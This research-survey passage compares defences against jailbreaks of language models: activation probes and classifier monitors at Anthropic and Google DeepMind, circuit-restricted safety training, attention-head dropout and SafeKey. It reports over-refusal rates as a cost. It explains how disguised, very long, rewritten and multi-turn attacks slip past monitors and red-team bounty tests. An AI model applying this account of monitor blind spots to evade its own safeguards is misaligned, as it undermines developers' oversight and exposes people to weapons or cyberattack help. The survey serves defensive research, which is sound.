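Half the prompts in Yin and colleagues' benchmarks are harmful, and in ordinary use the share is far smaller. Suppose a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, and a monitor flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of flagged prompts that are really harmful is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them, a 10% false-alarm rate means that fewer than 1% of flagged prompts are harmful. With a 0.05% false-alarm rate, 64% are. A monitor for a widely used model therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, even if it misses more attacks.

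*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only passes exchanges on and doesn't block them.

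The probe keeps running while the model writes its reply, which helps with disguises that become recognisable only in the reply, like those Chua and colleagues measured. An earlier version of Anthropic's system checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it with replies that looked harmless without the prompt.

Training a probe to work during a reply is harder than training it on finished text. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a harm probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at each position $t$, then weighted the training loss at that position by

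$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so it can treat a harmless opening as harmless whatever comes later. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The complete two-stage system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that read every exchange.

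In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. That is roughly an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, since some of the flags were presumably correct. The single classifier, which uses more compute, flagged slightly fewer queries, 0.038%. In separate tests, the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so researchers in sensitive fields may get more false alarms than average.

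Anthropic also had people try to break the system. This is a much harder test than a fixed set of prompts because the testers could revise their approach after each failure. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. Testers of the earlier system had found 13 attacks that worked on more than five questions, in 695,000 attempts.

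The new system is probably more robust, but one success is too few to be sure. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if successes were independent. Experts outside the bounty programme tested an intermediate version without the probe and found attacks that worked on all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

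### Dilution inside the monitor

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, for reasons closely related to the dilution hypothesis.

Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and all other tokens score −1. The average score is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but −0.99 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A probe that averages over the whole prompt would flag the first and miss the second. An attention probe takes a softmax-weighted average, so it can give the harmful tokens more weight, but the other tokens can still dilute their effect. One alternative is to average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest result, which would be 5 in both prompts.

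Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on prompts of up to about a million tokens and on shorter jailbreaks. For the last column, another language model rewrote each attack as a narrative.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
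| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The attention probe and the window probe did equally well on known jailbreaks, so both could detect attacks in short prompts. On long prompts, the attention probe missed nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that softmax dilution can defeat a safety measure, although here the dilution happens in the monitor, not in the model's refusal. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, presumably because the probe learned to score harmful tokens much higher than other text, but it raised training costs 22-fold.

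The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts and 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and cost over 10,000 times as much. Using Flash only when a probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

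None of the monitors handled the rewritten attacks well. The rewriting model tried only once per attack and got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's result is more encouraging, but its system also reads the reply and covers weapons questions, which may be easier to distinguish from legitimate work than cyberattacks are.

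### Training only one circuit

Monitors leave the model's tendency to comply unchanged. *SafeEvo* (October 2026) proposes a way to strengthen refusal itself while changing as little else as possible. Yu and colleagues call it Safety Circuit Alignment. They first find a refusal circuit in the MLP layers of the model before safety training, then allow the training to change only the neurons in that circuit:

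$$W'=W+MBA$$

$W$ is an original MLP matrix, and $BA$ is a small trainable correction like those used in low-rank adapters. $M$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each neuron in the circuit and 0 for all others, so the correction applies only to the circuit. All attention weights stay fixed.

The table compares ordinary adapters, which can change the whole model, with Safety Circuit Alignment. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary adapters first. XSTest includes unsafe requests as well as the harmless ones used to measure over-refusal.

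| Model and training | HarmBench attack success | Unsafe XSTest requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 17.0% / 5.7% | 50.5% / 62.0% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 0.6% / 6.9% | 30.5% / 47.5% | 28.4% / 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 0.6% / 2.5% | 40.0% / 51.0% | 7.6% / 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.0% / 0.6% | 53.0% / 48.5% | 2.8% / 3.2% |
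| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.0% / 36.0% | 34.8% / 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 16.4% / 7.6% | 26.5% / 21.5% | 4.8% / 5.6% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that their method reduces over-refusal on average. But in all six rows, the method that refused fewer harmless XSTest requests also answered more unsafe ones. On that test, Safety Circuit Alignment mostly seems to make the model less inclined to refuse, without making it better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. The HarmBench results are more favourable. With supervised training, for instance, the Llama model answered fewer HarmBench requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

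The choice of neurons matters for safety, but less for over-refusal. Over four supervised runs with Llama, average attack success on HarmBench was 5.5% when training changed the circuit and 20.3% when it changed an equal number of random parameters. In the main supervised comparison, models with random updates refused between 2.8% and 5.6% of harmless XSTest requests, about the same range as models with circuit updates. Much of the benefit for over-refusal therefore seems to come from changing few parameters, regardless of which ones.

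Training only particular components can still have severe side effects. Yu and colleagues also tested an earlier method, SN-Tune, which trains only neurons identified as important to safety. It cut Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench to zero, but the model then refused 86.4% of harmless XSTest requests, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 50.3% to 31.5%.

These benchmarks contain only undisguised requests, so the results don't show whether the method makes disguises less effective. A strengthened circuit could fail to respond to disguised requests, as the MLP changes did in Jain and colleagues' artificial language.

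### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Besides silencing heads, they compared how strongly the eight most important heads in Llama-2 wrote along the refusal direction for plain and disguised requests. The heads' combined contribution was lower for disguised requests, and different attacks weakened different heads. If refusal depended less on any few heads, a disguise would have to disrupt more heads to prevent it.

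Their method randomly switches off half the attention heads in every layer while the model trains on refusals of harmful requests. It doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average size of the signal the same. If refusal depends on one head, it fails in about half of these training steps, compared with about 3% if any one of five heads is enough. Training therefore favours solutions in which several heads can each produce the refusal. The method leaves every head on for harmless requests, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

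After this training, harmful replies rose much more slowly as Huang and colleagues silenced more heads, so refusal was spread across more of them. Disguised requests also worked far less often. In tests of four models against four types of attack, the original models gave harmful replies to between 38% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and attack. After retraining, the rates were 4% or lower, except that Qwen-2 still gave harmful replies to 21% of prompts under one attack and 8% under another.

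Over-refusal hardly changed. On OR-Bench-Hard, it rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. The retrained models also did about as well as before on most general tests.

The results are impressive, but the main comparison is with the original models. The retrained models also received additional safety training, which might have blocked some attacks even without the random switching of heads. Training a model on the same data without the switching would show how much the spreading itself contributes. The attacks were also published methods, none of them designed to defeat this defence.

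Silencing heads also imitates a disguise imperfectly, because training switches off heads at random, while surrounding text can push many heads in the same direction at once. Five interchangeable heads offer little protection if the same text suppresses all of them. Yin and colleagues found that disguises strengthen some heads and suppress others, which gives some reason to expect that spreading refusal across more heads would help, provided it reaches heads the disguise doesn't suppress.

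Changing only a small circuit limits what safety training can damage, but it may also make refusal depend more on that circuit. Anyone with access to the weights could then remove refusal by disabling that circuit, as Yu and colleagues did with the weaker circuits in models without safety training. Spreading refusal more widely removes some of these single points of failure, but allows training to alter more of the model.

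The two approaches could be compatible, because one limits which MLP neurons change and the other limits how much refusal depends on particular attention heads. Yu and colleagues found several different circuits in the same model, so they could also train two or three with little overlap. They could then switch off one circuit to test whether the others still protect the model.

### Linking a restated request to refusal

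Reasoning models offer another place to intervene, because they usually restate a request before working out how to answer it. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the first sentence after this restatement usually indicates whether the model will go on to comply. They collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. When given only the restatement, the same model classified the request as unsafe in 80% of cases. In those cases, the restatement contained enough information to identify the request as unsafe, but the model had still complied.

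SafeKey adds two objectives to ordinary safety training. The first trains two simple classifiers to predict whether the request is safe, one from the model's internal vectors for the request and the restatement together, and the other from the vectors for the restatement alone. This also adjusts the model, so that the vectors carry a clearer safety signal. The developer discards the classifiers after training. The second objective hides the original request from attention and trains the model to write the next sentence using only the restatement.

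The table shows average harmfulness across six tests, most of them containing unfamiliar requests or attacks, and refusals on 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model size | Harmful replies, ordinary safety training | Harmful replies, SafeKey | Over-refusal, original model | Over-refusal, ordinary safety training | Over-refusal, SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 25.6% | 17.8% | 5.6% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
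| 8 billion | 23.2% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 17.4% | 21.8% |
| 14 billion | 17.6% | 11.1% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 16.8% |

SafeKey clearly makes the models safer, but it also raises over-refusal by four to seven percentage points, on top of the large increase from ordinary safety training. Zhou and colleagues argue that borderline harmless requests are rare in practice. That may be true overall, but people such as nurses and security researchers often need to ask ordinary questions that sound dangerous.

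Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still produced harmful replies from the SafeKey models 31% to 40% of the time. These attacks were collected from other models or an earlier version, so the test did not include an attacker who could adjust to the SafeKey models.

The classifiers account for most of SafeKey's benefit. Used alone, they reduced harmful replies by 6 to 7 percentage points in each model. Hiding the request, the objective most directly aimed at attention, reduced them by only 0.8, 0.9 and 3.4 points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, SafeKey increased the attention that the deciding sentence gave to the restatement, while attention to the original request stayed about the same. This is consistent with the attention explanation, but the measurement covers only the final layer of the model trained with both objectives, so it can't show that greater attention caused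 the improvement.

### How much each defence relies on the attention explanation

Monitors need only a readable signal of harm, so they could work even if the attention explanation were wrong. Their success is evidence against the idea that surrounding text hides the harm from the entire model, but the signal could still be diluted in the heads that contribute to refusal while surviving elsewhere. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, hiding the request in code seemed to keep the harm from registering anywhere in the prompt. A monitor would have little chance of catching such a disguise unless it also read the reply.

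Safety Circuit Alignment doesn't depend on the explanation either, because its changes to MLP layers could strengthen refusal without any change in attention. Randomly removing heads during training is based on the idea that refusal relies too heavily on a few heads. It could help equally whether disguises weaken those heads by drawing attention away or the heads copy opposing material from the surrounding text.

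SafeKey's second objective comes closest to the attention explanation because it forces the model to use a particular part of the context. But that part is the model's own restatement rather than the harmful words in the prompt. The objective would also make sense if the original failure came from how later layers used the information.

The attention-only adapters from Suresh and colleagues also gave strong protection without increasing over-refusal. A separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 48.3% of the same jailbreak prompts. Even this defence could work if the attention explanation were false, because the adapters may not have changed where the heads attend. Researchers could test this by running the adapted model with its attention weights held at their original values. If it still refused, the protection would not depend on restoring attention to the harmful request.
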